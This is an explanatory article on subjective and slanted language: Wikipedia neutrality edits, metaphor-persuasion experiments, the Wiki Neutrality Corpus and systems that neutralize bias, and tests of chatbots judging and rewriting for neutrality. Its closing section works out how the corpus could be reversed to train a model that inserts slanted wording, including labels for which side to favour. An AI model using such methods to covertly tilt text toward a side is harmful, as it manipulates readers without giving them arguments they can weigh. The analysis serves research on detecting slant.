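# Adding opinion to machine-generated text, and whether it changes readers' views

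## Subjective language: how a text can lean without a false statement

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of writing to generate text. The people who train or operate one can make it add praise, blame or doubt to a news summary or encyclopedia entry that could have kept to the facts. Subjective language is wording that conveys the writer's feeling, judgement or stance along with the facts. Researchers study whether a text leans consistently to one side (whether it has a slant), whether readers notice, and whether their views change. A plainly slanted text may not change anyone's views, and readers who notice no slant may still be influenced by it.

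None of this needs a false statement. Take a plain sentence and three rewrites of it:

- The minister said that the new road had shortened journeys to the coast.
- The minister said that the *lavish* new road had shortened journeys to the coast.
- The minister *revealed* that the new road had shortened journeys to the coast.
- The minister said that the new road had, *supposedly*, shortened journeys to the coast.

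If the minister did say so and journeys did get shorter, none of the four sentences contains a false statement. "Lavish" adds a verdict on the spending. "Revealed" takes the shorter journeys for granted, because only something true can be revealed, so the reader accepts them as fact without seeing an argument. "Supposedly" raises doubt without giving a reason.

### Framing bias and epistemological bias

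The standard names for these effects come from Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013), in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*. They collected edits from Wikipedia articles whose neutrality was in dispute, and kept the short ones whose comments mentioned point of view. Each edit provided a biased sentence and its replacement. They define framing bias as the use of subjective words or words tied to one point of view, such as "lavish". Epistemological bias comes from wording, such as "revealed" or "supposedly", that makes a claim seem more or less believable, often by presupposing it. In a sample of 100 edits, 57 dealt with framing bias and 43 with epistemological bias.

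| Bias | Device | Share of edits | Example of an edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framing | One-sided term | 38% | forces "liberated" → "captured" the eastern half of Jerusalem |
| Framing | Subjective intensifier | 19% | "fantastic" → "accurate" reproductions |
| Epistemological | Entailment: a word that implies something further | 25% | he "murdered" → "killed" three policemen |
| Epistemological | Assertive verb: sets how certain a claim sounds | 11% | he "claimed" → "stated" |
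| Epistemological | Hedge: weakens the writer's commitment | 4% | a "possibly higher" → "higher" standard of living |
| Epistemological | Factive verb: presupposes that the claim is true | 3% | research "revealed" → "indicated" |

Epistemological bias can make a claim sound either more or less widely accepted than it is. It is hard to catch with a list of banned words, because the same verb can be neutral or biased depending on whether reliable sources accept the claim that follows. In one article, an editor replaced "pointed out" with "said" because the claim was disputed. In another, an editor changed the verb to "points out" because the original made the claim that slavery was a horrible and cruel practice sound like one man's opinion.

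Framing bias is hard to detect because many of the words carry no obvious emotion. Recasens and colleagues listed 654 words that editors had repeatedly removed or replaced for the sake of neutrality. Of these, 433, including "abortion", "same-sex" and "execute", appeared in neither of two existing dictionaries of subjective and emotional words. The researchers then trained a statistical model to find the biased word in sentences where an editor had changed just one. It chose correctly 34 percent of the time, and 59 percent when allowed three guesses. People given the same task did only slightly better.

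The editors were following Wikipedia's written neutral point of view policy (NPOV), which requires them to represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, fairly and in proportion, and to keep their own opinions out. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, separate the policy into tone and due weight. The tone requirement forbids stating opinions as facts or facts as opinions, so "Scientists believe that the Earth is round" breaks it. Due weight means giving each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources. An article that follows the policy can therefore be quite negative about its subject if the sources are, and it need not find a middle position in a controversy. Johnson and colleagues consider due weight as important as tone and often much harder to assess.

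### Wording, selection and open argument

Replacing a loaded word corrects only a text's tone. A writer could follow the plain sentence about the road with the cost overrun and the farms that lost land, or with the fall in accidents, and the two paragraphs would lean in opposite directions even though neither used a loaded word. A text can lean through its wording, its selection of facts, or open argument, as when a columnist writes that the ministry should never have built the road and gives reasons.

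Selection is probably the most powerful of these for a writer who wants to stay accurate. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) lists methods such as leaving out key facts, picking unrepresentative examples, treating some facts as important and others as trivial, and casting doubt on a source's credibility. He says there are so many of these methods that even the most biased media outlets very rarely lie outright.

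Experiments with language models often mix slanted adjectives, omitted facts and added arguments. A model told to favour one side can make all three changes in a single pass. If readers' views then shift, researchers can't tell which change caused it.

A second distinction is between persuasion and manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. Stray similarly argues that whether a chatbot was biased depends on why people's voting intentions shifted after talking to it, since they may have heard a better argument.

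Open argument is the easiest kind of lean to inspect, because the reasons are on the page. Selection of facts is the hardest, because readers cannot examine a fact that is missing. Slanted wording falls in between, since readers can see a word like "lavish" but the text gives no reason for it that they could accept or reject. Only experiments can show whether readers give such words any thought.

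### Experiments on wording before language models

The best-known experiment on verb choice tested memory rather than opinion. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going, varying one verb in the question. The students' estimates averaged about 40 miles an hour when the verb was "smashed into" and 34 when it was "hit". In a second experiment, 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed" wrongly reported a week later that they had seen broken glass, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit". However, people judge speed badly, and an uncertain guess is easier to influence than a political view.

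*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) tested something closer to political opinion. In the first experiment, 485 students read a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and "lurking" in every neighbourhood, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same crime figures. When asked what Addison should do, 74 percent of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent of the virus group; the rest favoured social reform. In a second experiment, the versions differed by only one word ("Crime is a beast/virus ravaging the city of Addison"), and 71 percent of the beast group still proposed enforcement, compared with 54 percent of the virus group.

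Two other experiments in the paper limit this result. When people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a version without the metaphor, the gap disappeared (64 and 65 percent). When people chose which aspect of the problem to investigate further, the metaphor affected their choice if it was in the first sentence of the report, but not if it was in the last. The paper's explanation is that an early metaphor shapes how people take in everything after it.

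When asked to mark the most influential part of the report, only 3 percent of participants in the first experiment and 7 percent in the second chose the metaphor. Most chose the crime statistics, which were the same for everyone. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found the same pattern when people picked from a list of policies instead of thinking up their own.

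Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four replications, one in Dutch and three in English, and added a neutral version that simply called crime "a problem". None found an effect of the metaphor. The first three, with about 250 people each, were too small to rule out a small effect, since by the researchers' own calculation each had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting one. The fourth had 1,026 people, enough to give it a good chance of detecting a small effect.

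Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policy options differently. In 2011 people had rated neighbourhood watch programmes as closer to enforcement, but in 2014 a new group of 242 people rated them as closer to reform. When that option was counted as reform, the pooled data from Steen's fourth experiment and a new one showed that 34.0 percent of people who read the beast metaphor chose enforcement, compared with 29.6 percent of those who read the virus metaphor. Under the old coding, the virus group chose enforcement more often. The new ratings support the recoding, but the result is fragile because its direction depends on how one option is classified.

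The second new experiment is better evidence because it dropped the troublesome option and offered only police patrols or education reform. Among 521 people, 61.0 percent of those who read the beast version chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of those who read the virus version. This gap is less than half the original one and only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

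A German replication with 115 people provides even weaker evidence. Christmann and Göhring (2016) report a success in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*. But the effect reached significance on a test that counts only differences in the expected direction, and only after they excluded answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When they included those answers, as the original procedure did, the difference was no longer significant.

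A single metaphor probably has a small effect under some conditions, and the 2011 figures probably overstate it. The finding about awareness has held up better, although most readers did notice the word, even if they did not think of it as an influence. In the 2015 analysis, about 65 percent could recall "beast" or "virus" when asked to fill in the blank, and they were no more swayed than those who could not.

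### Reading a standardized effect

These studies report percentages, scores and ranks, which cannot be compared directly. Researchers therefore divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. The result is a standardized effect, or Cohen's *d*. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Steen and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 2 by how many of their top two policies were enforcement measures. In the fourth experiment, beast readers averaged 1.05 and virus readers 1.09, with a standard deviation of about 0.73. The effect is (1.05 − 1.09) / 0.73, or roughly −0.05, which is close to zero and opposite to the predicted direction. In the second experiment, they had also asked people for their preferences before reading. The average across all versions rose from 0.75 to 1.15, or about 0.55 standard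 deviations if we use the same 0.73. If answers followed a bell curve, the average person after reading would score higher than about 70 percent of people before reading. Learning that a city had a crime problem apparently changed answers far more than the choice of metaphor did, though part of the rise may come from the questions, since the first concerned large American cities in general and the second concerned Addison.

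Some researchers report a correlation, *r*, instead, and doubling a small *r* gives an approximate *d*. Sopory and Dillard's *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, found that metaphorical messages were more persuasive than literal ones, with an effect of *r* = .07, or a *d* of about 0.14. The effect rose to *r* = .42 under the best conditions, when a message used a single novel metaphor early on for a subject the audience already knew. Some slanted words have a sizeable effect and many have none, even though the average is near 0.14.

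### How a language model comes to lean

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next one based on the text so far and then selecting one. After "The minister", the words "said", "revealed" and "claimed" each have some probability, and a slant is a consistent tilt in such choices. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the numbers inside the model and therefore the probabilities wherever it is used. A prompt changes only the text that the model continues from. For example, "write this as a critic of the ministry would" is enough to make "lavish" more likely. Slant that someone requests is prompted slant, and slant that a model shows by default is latent slant.

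Simon describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 models, and their views moved by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model further to be persuasive increased this shift more than using a bigger one did, and prompting it to pack in facts also helped. The models argued with evidence, so we can infer little from this result about how subjective adjectives and verbs affect readers.

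### Who decides what is neutral

Training a model to write neutral text, or measuring how far it strays from neutrality, requires a standard, and people disagree about what that standard should be. Suresh, Wu and Grossglauser (2023) write in *It's All Relative* that "subjectivity itself seems to be subjective". People who label texts as biased or unbiased often disagree, and the threshold changes with the topic, since an acceptable article on abortion may well contain more opinion than a biased one on chemistry. The researchers instead ask which of two versions is more biased, a question on which people agree more often. They checked 100 of Wikipedia's neutrality edits themselves and judged that 82 had reduced bias, while the other 18 had done no harm but had not clearly helped.

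Comparing two drafts can rank them without showing that either is fair. Stray argues that "objectivity" cannot settle whether a draft is fair, because a writer told to present just the facts still has to decide which facts matter. A model that never changed anyone's mind would not solve the problem either, because it would have to hide good arguments. He proposes a test called maximum equal approval. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly represents their view among others, not whether they agree with it. The best answer is the one with the highest approval rate among those that all sides approve of equally. An answer approved by 50 percent of each side would therefore beat one approved by 80 percent of one side and 30 percent of the other.

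The test's main attraction is that it replaces a philosophical argument with a survey. But somebody must still decide who the sides are and which views are too marginal to count. On the most bitterly disputed subjects, partisans see bias in even the most careful account, and Stray concedes that the best available answer on the war in Gaza might satisfy only 20 percent of each side. He also expects the test to reward accuracy because people will not approve of an answer that leaves out important evidence, but they will do so only if they care more about evidence than about winning.

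Stray presents equal approval as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, but the two can conflict. The policy gives a view space according to its standing in reliable sources. Equal approval weights every recognized side equally, whatever its size, so a small group that wanted more space than the sources justify could keep the score low by refusing to approve.

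## The Wiki Neutrality Corpus: sentence pairs taken from Wikipedia edits

*Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, which contains about 180,000 sentence pairs. Each pair consists of a sentence that a Wikipedia editor considered biased and the version that replaced it. The pairs come from Wikipedia's record of earlier article versions and editors' comments on their changes. Because these editors already enforce a written rule on neutrality, researchers can use their decisions instead of defining neutrality themselves. Much later work on neutralizing, which means removing subjective language from a sentence while keeping its meaning, uses this corpus or one built the same way. Swapping the two sentences in each pair gives training data for adding opinion.

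### How the researchers built the corpus

Recasens and colleagues' earlier collection covered 7,464 articles that Wikipedia listed as neutrality disputes in early 2013, according to *Mind Your POV* (2018). Pryzant and colleagues searched for edits made between 2004 and 2019 whose comments gave neutrality as a reason, and found 423,823. Such a comment does not guarantee that the edit removed bias, because an editor may fix a typo or add a source in the same step. The researchers therefore threw out any revision that did one of the following:

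- changed more than one sentence
- changed fewer than four characters
- changed more than half of the words
- consisted mostly of proper nouns
- corrected spelling or grammar
- added references or links
- changed tables, punctuation or other elements outside the prose

To match old sentences with new ones, the researchers compared each sentence with those in a window of five, scored each comparison for word overlap, and paired the two sentences that overlapped most. They then dropped the pairs whose lengths differed most.

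This left 181,496 pairs. The average sentence had 28 words, of which the editor had changed about four. In 55,503 pairs the editor had changed or deleted a single word. The researchers also kept 385,639 neighbouring sentences that the editor had left alone, and counted them as neutral. Some of these may not be neutral, since an editor may leave a sentence alone without having considered it.

The pairs carry no labels for the type of bias, so the researchers labelled a random 500 by hand. They added demographic bias to the categories of framing and epistemological bias. Demographic bias is wording that presupposes something about a gender, race or other group.

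| Type | Share | Biased version | Editor's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framing | 57.7% | Most of the gameplay is *pilfered from* DDR. | … *based on* DDR. |
| Epistemological | 25.0% | He started writing books *revealing* a vast world conspiracy | … *alleging* a vast world conspiracy |
| Demographic | 11.7% | *A lead programmer* usually spends *his career* mired in obscurity. | *Lead programmers* … *their careers* mired in obscurity. |
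| Noise (no bias removed) | 5.6% | the Battle of *Bassorah* | the Battle of *the Camel* |

In the third pair, the editor removed the assumption that programmers are men but kept the phrase "mired in obscurity", so even the neutral sentence in a pair can contain an opinion.

Neutrality edits were most common in articles on history, politics, philosophy, sports and language, and least common in fields such as meteorology. They also came mainly from experienced editors. People with less than a month on the site made 15 percent of the edits in the corpus, compared with 34 percent in a random sample of other edits.

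### How the system rewrites a sentence

Pryzant and colleagues built two systems. The one they call "modular" has a detector that finds subjective words and an editing network that rewrites the sentence.

The detector relies on BERT, a Google language model that turns each word into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in that sentence. The researchers added the clues that Recasens and colleagues had used, such as lists of hedges and factive verbs, and put a label for the article's topic in front of the sentence. For each word the detector then calculates

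*p* = σ(*b*·*W*₁ + *e*·*W*₂ + *c*)

where *b* is BERT's list of numbers for the word, *e* encodes the clues, and *W*₁, *W*₂ and *c* are values that the detector learns. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so *p* works as the probability that the word is subjective. The training answers come from comparing the two halves of a pair: 1 for a word that the editor changed or deleted, 0 for a word that stayed.

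The editing network uses a design developed for machine translation. It stores a list of numbers, *h*, for each word it reads, then writes a new sentence word by word and can copy words from the original. The researchers first trained it on only the neutral sentences. They shuffled the words slightly, dropped about a quarter of them and had the network restore the sentence, which taught it how ordinary Wikipedia prose reads.

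A "join embedding" connects the two parts:

*h*′ = *h* + *p*·*v*

Here *v* is one learned list of numbers, the same for every word. If the detector gives "revealing" a probability of 0.9, that word's *h* receives nearly all of *v*, while the *h* of a word with a probability of 0.01 barely changes. The editing network learns to rewrite words that carry a lot of *v* and copy the others.

Because *p* is an ordinary number, a person can overrule the detector by setting *p* by hand. Pryzant and colleagues tried this on the headline "Paul Ryan desperately searches for a new focus amid Russia scandal". The system deleted "desperately" when they selected it, but it also deleted "scandal" when they selected that, leaving the headline to end with the meaningless "amid Russia".

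Most words in a neutral sentence also appear in the biased one, so a network could do well in training by copying everything. To discourage this, the researchers gave new words extra weight in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

*L*(*s*, *t*) = −Σ λ(*tᵢ*, *s*) · log *P*(*tᵢ* | *s*, *t*₁ … *tᵢ*₋₁) + *k*

λ(*tᵢ*, *s*) = 1.3 if the word *tᵢ* does not occur in *s*, and 1 if it does

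In this formula, *s* is the biased sentence, *t* is the editor's version, and *k* is a term that discourages repetition. The loss grows when a word the editor wrote is given a low probability, and the penalty is 30 percent higher if that word is new, such as "alleging". If the editor only deleted a word, the neutral version contains no new words, so the weighting has no effect.

The second system, "concurrent", passes BERT's numbers directly to the writing stage. It is easier to train, but it has no *p* for a person to inspect or change.

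### Why copying the input scores 91

The researchers trained both systems on 53,803 of the one-word pairs and tested them on 1,000 others. One of their measures was BLEU, the overlap score they had also used to match sentences. BLEU measures what share of a text's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also appears in a reference (here the editor's version), and combines the four shares into a score out of 100.

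Suppose an editor replaced one word in the middle of a 26-word sentence, the average length in this set. The biased original shares 25 of its 26 words with the edited version, 23 of 25 two-word runs, 21 of 24 three-word runs and 19 of 23 four-word runs. A system that copied the original unchanged would therefore get a BLEU score of about 89. On the test sentences, copying scored 91.33.

The human ratings are more useful. Crowdworkers who had passed a short test compared each original with its rewrite without knowing which was which. They rated the difference in bias and in fluency from −2 to 2, and the change in meaning from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different).

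| Version | BLEU | Exact match with editor | Bias | Fluency | Change in meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input, unchanged | 91.33 | 0% | – | – | – |
| Detected word deleted | 92.43 | 38.2% | −0.32 | −0.25 | 1.11 |
| Standard translation model (Transformer) | 86.40 | 24.3% | −0.46 | −0.26 | 0.91 |
| Modular system | 93.52 | 45.8% | −0.47 | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Concurrent system | 93.94 | 44.9% | −0.42 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
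| Editor's own version | 100 | 100% | −0.55 | −0.08 | 1.13 |

The translation model had a lower BLEU score than copying the original sentence unchanged, yet raters thought it removed about as much bias as the modular system did. A two-point BLEU gain over copying is therefore very weak evidence of greater neutrality. The rate of exact matches with the editor's version tracked the bias ratings better, though still loosely.

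The modular system achieved about 85 percent of the reduction that editors did. The editors' versions moved the rating by only about half a point, which is not surprising for a one-word change, and they changed the meaning more than either system did. Removing bias partly conflicts with keeping the meaning, because the claim that a conspiracy exists is part of what "revealing" means.

Exact matching is too strict. Pryzant and colleagues examined 50 failures and found that in 42 percent of them the system had made a different change from the editor's. Four-fifths of those changes were valid ways to neutralize the sentence, so about a third of the failures were acceptable. In another 38 percent, the system had changed nothing. Some failures were plainly bad. For example, where an editor had changed a man's "exploitation" of leased labor to his "use" of it, the system wrote "His actions of leased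 labor".

The researchers also tested the systems on partisan books and magazines, partisan news headlines and Donald Trump's campaign speeches. Raters found that the modular system reduced bias by between 0.51 and 0.56 on all three, though it often made the text less fluent. The concurrent system made a reliable difference only on the headlines. Some changes didn't obviously make the text more neutral. For example, both systems replaced "activists" with "critics" in a sentence about people who had filed a lawsuit.

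### Finding the biased word

Pryzant and colleagues tested detection separately by comparing how often their detector and about 3,000 crowdworkers could identify the word that the editor had changed. The detector was correct 75.9 percent of the time and the crowdworkers 54.3 percent.

Recasens and colleagues' model scored 34 percent on their smaller collection. Pryzant and colleagues trained a model with the same kind of clues on the new corpus, and it scored 61.7 percent. The test sentences differ, but much of the progress since 2013 probably came from having more examples. BERT alone scored 74.4 percent, and adding both the hand-made clues and the topic label raised that by only 1.5 points.

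This task is easier than it sounds, because every test sentence contains exactly one word that an editor objected to. In practice, someone first has to decide whether a sentence is biased at all. In *WIKIBIAS*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested models on that decision with 4,099 sentence pairs from Wikipedia edits, which trained annotators had labelled by hand. The most accurate model was right about 73 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a program that always answered "neutral". Individual annotators reached about 93 percent, but they could see the editor's replacement next to the original.

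Naming the type of bias is harder still. In work from 2023, reported in *Subjective Multi-Bias Detection with Large Language Models*, Li and Zhu (2026) used the WIKIBIAS data to train classifiers on top of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Averaged over the three types, the classifiers had an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.33 for BERT. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The classifiers did much better on framing bias (0.75) than on epistemological bias (0.52), as one would expect if a verb is biased only when the claim after it is open to dispute. But they also missed some framing bias. For example, they labelled as neutral a sentence about parents who wanted a "rigorous education" for their children, which annotators had marked as biased.

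### General-purpose models as judges and as rewriters

The systems described so far all learned directly from Wikipedia edits. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a general-purpose chatbot model could apply the neutrality policy from instructions alone. They first posted the study in 2024, and it used GPT-4 (gpt-4-0125-preview), GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo) and Mistral Medium. Bayer and Bri, in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, describe GPT-3.5 as "by now rather dated". The results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

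For the detection test, the researchers asked each model to label 300 sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, half of them biased originals and half editors' neutral versions. Guessing would score 50 percent. Accuracy ranged from 53 to 63 percent across three models and six prompts. Giving the models the text of the policy, or ten examples of editors' decisions, made no reliable difference. The study's headline figure of 64 percent comes from an additional experiment, in which GPT-4 received 20 examples with explanations. That experiment used only 90 test sentences, too few for a one-point difference to be meaningful.

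The models also erred in different directions. Without examples, GPT-3.5 called 83 percent of the sentences biased, while Mistral Medium leaned toward "neutral" and GPT-4 was balanced. The models tended to label a sentence correctly when it contained an obviously loaded word like "brilliant", but such words also led to errors. One neutral sentence reported that an advertisement had called Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 labelled it biased for stating an opinion as fact, although the sentence attributed the opinion to the advertisement.

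Rewriting went better. The researchers gave 200 biased sentences to GPT-4, told it that the sentences broke the policy, and asked for neutral versions under four different prompts. On average, GPT-4 removed 79 percent of the words that the Wikipedia editor had removed, but the editor had removed only 37 percent of the words that GPT-4 did. Excluding common words such as "the", GPT-4 added or removed about 14 words per sentence, compared with fewer than four for the editors. Editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it deleted. Telling GPT-4 to change as little as possible reduced the extra changes but didn't eliminate them.

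They then showed 147 people in the United States an original sentence with two rewrites, one by GPT-4 and one by the Wikipedia editor, without saying which was which. Participants chose GPT-4's version as the more neutral about 70 percent of the time and as the more fluent about 61 percent of the time. The gap was similar in a pilot study where people could call the two equal, which they did in 21 percent of cases.

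### Why weak detection and popular rewrites can go together

In the rewriting test, the prompt stated that the sentence was biased, so GPT-4 only had to find things to change. A model that treats every strong word as biased will often change the right one. In the detection test, the same tendency leads it to label neutral sentences as biased. This did not count against GPT-4 in the comparison that readers made, because every original was biased and there were no neutral sentences to rewrite needlessly.

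The two tests also had different judges. The detection score measured agreement with one Wikipedia editor, while the preference score came from members of the public, who may have rewarded general polish. In one sentence about a language of Java, for example, the editor only removed "unfortunately", but GPT-4 also tidied the rest. Readers asked about neutrality could easily have preferred the tidier version.

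GPT-4's version may sometimes have been better than the editor's. One article said a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which sounds more certain, whereas GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" under one prompt and "provides services for" under another. In another case, the editor and one of GPT-4's versions removed "noted" before a photographer's name, but GPT-4's other version called him "widely recognized for his contributions to photography".

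The study gives good evidence that lay readers like these rewrites, but weak evidence that the rewrites follow Wikipedia's policy. It did not test whether the rewrites change readers' beliefs about the subject.

A newer model shows a similar pattern. In *TSM-Bench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini neutralize English sentences after seeing five examples. A classifier accepted 91 percent of the results as neutral in style, but their BLEU score against the editors' versions was only 55. The biased originals in WIKIBIAS scored 80 when left unchanged, so the model's rewrites were probably further from the editors' versions than the originals were.

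Instructions may matter more for rewriting than they did for detection. In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) collected 107 disputed sentences from the noticeboard where Wikipedia editors argue about neutrality. DeepSeek-V4 fixed 32.7 percent of them without the neutrality policy, 63.5 percent with the whole policy as a list of more than 100 rules, and 68.2 percent with only the rules that applied to the sentence. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, went from 6.5 to 64.5 percent.

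The researchers used a language model to judge whether each violation had been fixed. They checked its verdicts against those of two human raters on 40 cases and found the same ranking of methods. Johnson and colleagues still advise caution about using language models as judges, partly because most commercial models have been trained on Wikipedia.

### Limits of the corpus

**Label noise.** Pryzant and colleagues judged that 5.6 percent of their sample had nothing to do with bias. Zhong and colleagues judged that about 13 percent of a first sample of 499 pairs were not biased, and 17 percent of the 4,099 pairs they annotated fully. Similarly, Suresh and colleagues could see no clear reduction in bias in 18 out of 100 edits. Some of the neutral halves are also subjective. Madanagopal and Caverlee (2023) report in *Reinforced Sequence Training based Subjective Bias Correction* that when the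 original had bias in several places, more than 15 percent of the corrected sentences were still subjective.

Labeling errors at this rate cannot explain the poor detection results. If 17 percent of the "biased" labels were wrong, a perfect judge would still score about 91 percent on an evenly split test. Bias left in the neutral sentences would lower that score further, but it is very unlikely to lower it to 64 percent.

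Over 30 percent of neutrality revisions contain two or more changes, but Pryzant and colleagues trained their systems only on sentences with one changed word. On the WIKIBIAS test set, which includes longer and multiple edits, their modular system matched the editor's version 13.8 percent of the time. A classifier judged 51 percent of its output neutral, compared with 75 percent for BART, a pretrained model that Zhong and colleagues trained on all kinds of edits. Human raters also favored BART, scoring its reduction in bias at 0.59, compared with 0.31 for the modular system and 0.58 for the editors' own versions.

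Some of that gap comes from BART being a stronger model. A plain network trained on the same edits as BART scored 68 percent with the classifier but only 0.37 with human raters. Training on longer edits also doesn't prevent mistakes. When Zhong and colleagues examined 100 outputs from BART and the modular system, 12 percent had become more biased. For example, BART had shortened "himself or herself" to "himself".

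A single sentence often does not contain enough information to show whether it is biased. For example, the corpus counts as biased a sentence saying that on a clear day "they can see far over the great plains of illinois", and nobody could identify the problem without the article. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the word "dictator", which may be biased in one article and accurately reflect the sources in another.

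The filters make this worse, because an editor who wants to give a neglected view its due weight will usually add a source or write several new sentences, and Pryzant and colleagues discarded both kinds of edit. A model trained on the corpus therefore learns about tone and almost nothing about balance. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this with pairs of whole English paragraphs in which editors had changed at least three adjacent sentences. These pairs provide more context, but they still come from edits to wording.

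The corpus reflects one community's idea of neutrality, that of English Wikipedia. Each pair records one editor's judgement at one moment, and another editor might have disagreed. Of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions, 126 have a written neutrality policy, and their communities can interpret it differently. Quaremba and colleagues also collected sentence pairs in Portuguese and Vietnamese, but found far fewer neutrality edits in those languages than in English.

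Johnson and colleagues think models trained on editors' decisions are well suited to checking tone within Wikipedia. They warn against using such models on other texts without further evaluation, since they may misclassify a difference in style as bias. Developers have still used the corpus outside Wikipedia. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes a tool for machine-written news with a "Neutralise Bias" button, which runs models trained on these sentence pairs. The tool's developers report that the button cuts the probability of bias by 82 to 85 percent, but this probability is another model's estimate, not a rating by readers.

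Wikipedia's developers are more careful with their Tone Check feature, which prompts new editors to revise biased or promotional wording before experienced volunteers undo it. *AI/ML Request*, an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' public task tracker, lists 17 languages that the feature's model supports and requires a check of the model's precision before the feature goes live in any other language.

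## Training or instructing a model to add opinion

The sentence pairs in the Wiki Neutrality Corpus could also train a model to do the opposite of neutralizing. A developer would only have to swap the two halves of each pair, so that the editor's sentence is the input and the biased original is the target. For a pair about a video game that resembles *Dance Dance Revolution* (DDR), the swap gives:

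- Input: Most of the gameplay is *based on* DDR.
- Target: Most of the gameplay is *pilfered from* DDR.

No published system appears to have been trained this way. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey of methods for changing the style of a text, lists only one work on subjective bias, the neutralizing system of Pryzant and colleagues. Newer tools inspired by the corpus, such as *AutoJourn*, also aim to produce neutral text. But Pryzant and colleagues described their method in enough detail to work out what would happen if someone reversed it.

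### Running the pairs backwards

The DDR pair would cause little trouble. The editor replaced two words with two others, so the neutral sentence still has words where the opinion belongs, and the model only needs to learn that "based on" can become "pilfered from". The loss also works the same way in both directions, because it gives extra weight to target words missing from the input, and each direction has two.

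Deletions are harder to reverse. Suppose an editor cut "lavish" from "The minister opened the lavish new road to the coast". A neutralizing model has to find the word and drop it. A reversed model receives only the remaining nine words, so it has to choose both a word to add and where to put it. Many of the ten possible positions would suit an opinionated word, as in "the *embattled* minister", "*finally* opened" or "the *unspoilt* coast", but training treats only "lavish" before "new" as correct.

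Deletions probably make up about half of the one-word pairs. When Pryzant and colleagues deleted whichever word their detector had flagged, the result matched the editor's sentence in 38.2 percent of the test pairs, so at least that many must be deletions. The estimate of half is higher because the detector picked the right word only about three-quarters of the time.

The detector would not help with these pairs. It learns from the input words that are missing from the target. When the target only adds a word, no input words are missing, so the detector learns to flag nothing. The network that writes the new sentence then gets no signal about where to make a change. A developer would have to label the gaps between words instead.

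A reversed model might also learn to leave sentences unchanged. If the new word could go in any of ten positions, copying the next word is the safer choice at almost every step, so a system that always writes the most likely word would often add nothing. Sampling words in proportion to their probabilities would produce more insertions, but also odder ones.

The token-weighted loss, which has no effect when an editor only deletes a word, does have one here. In the reversed pair, "lavish" is new and has a weight of 1.3, while the nine ordinary words have a weight of 1 each:

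1.3 / (9 + 1.3) = 0.126

"Lavish" therefore carries 12.6 percent of the total weight instead of 10 percent. The extra weight barely changes the word's share of the loss, because the loss multiplies each weight by the model's error on that word, and "lavish" is much harder to guess than the copied words. If the model gives each copied word a probability of 0.99 and "lavish" a probability of 0.01, "lavish" accounts for 98.1 percent of the loss without the extra weight and 98.5 percent with it.

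The biggest problem for anyone who wants to persuade is that the pairs don't label which side the biased sentence favours. One reversed pair adds "pilfered", which criticizes a game, while another changes Go from "one of the deepest" games to "the deepest", which praises it. A model trained on both would learn to sound opinionated about games, but not whether to praise or attack a particular one. The label that Pryzant and colleagues put in front of each sentence gives only the article's topic. A developer could add a second label, such as "favourable" or "hostile". *PowerTransformer* (2020) uses labels in a similar way. Its developers sorted sentences from short stories into three levels of agency, roughly how much a character acts instead of being acted on, and the system revises a sentence toward the requested level.

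Some pairs would teach a reversed model to change more than the tone. Nearly 12 percent involve demographic bias, so the model would learn to turn "humanity" into "mankind". In another pair, the editor had added "its promoters hope" to a sentence about what a new downtown would bring back. Reversing this pair would teach the model to delete the attribution and state the hope as a fact. Similarly, "pilfered" accuses the game's makers of theft, which nothing in the neutral sentence supports.

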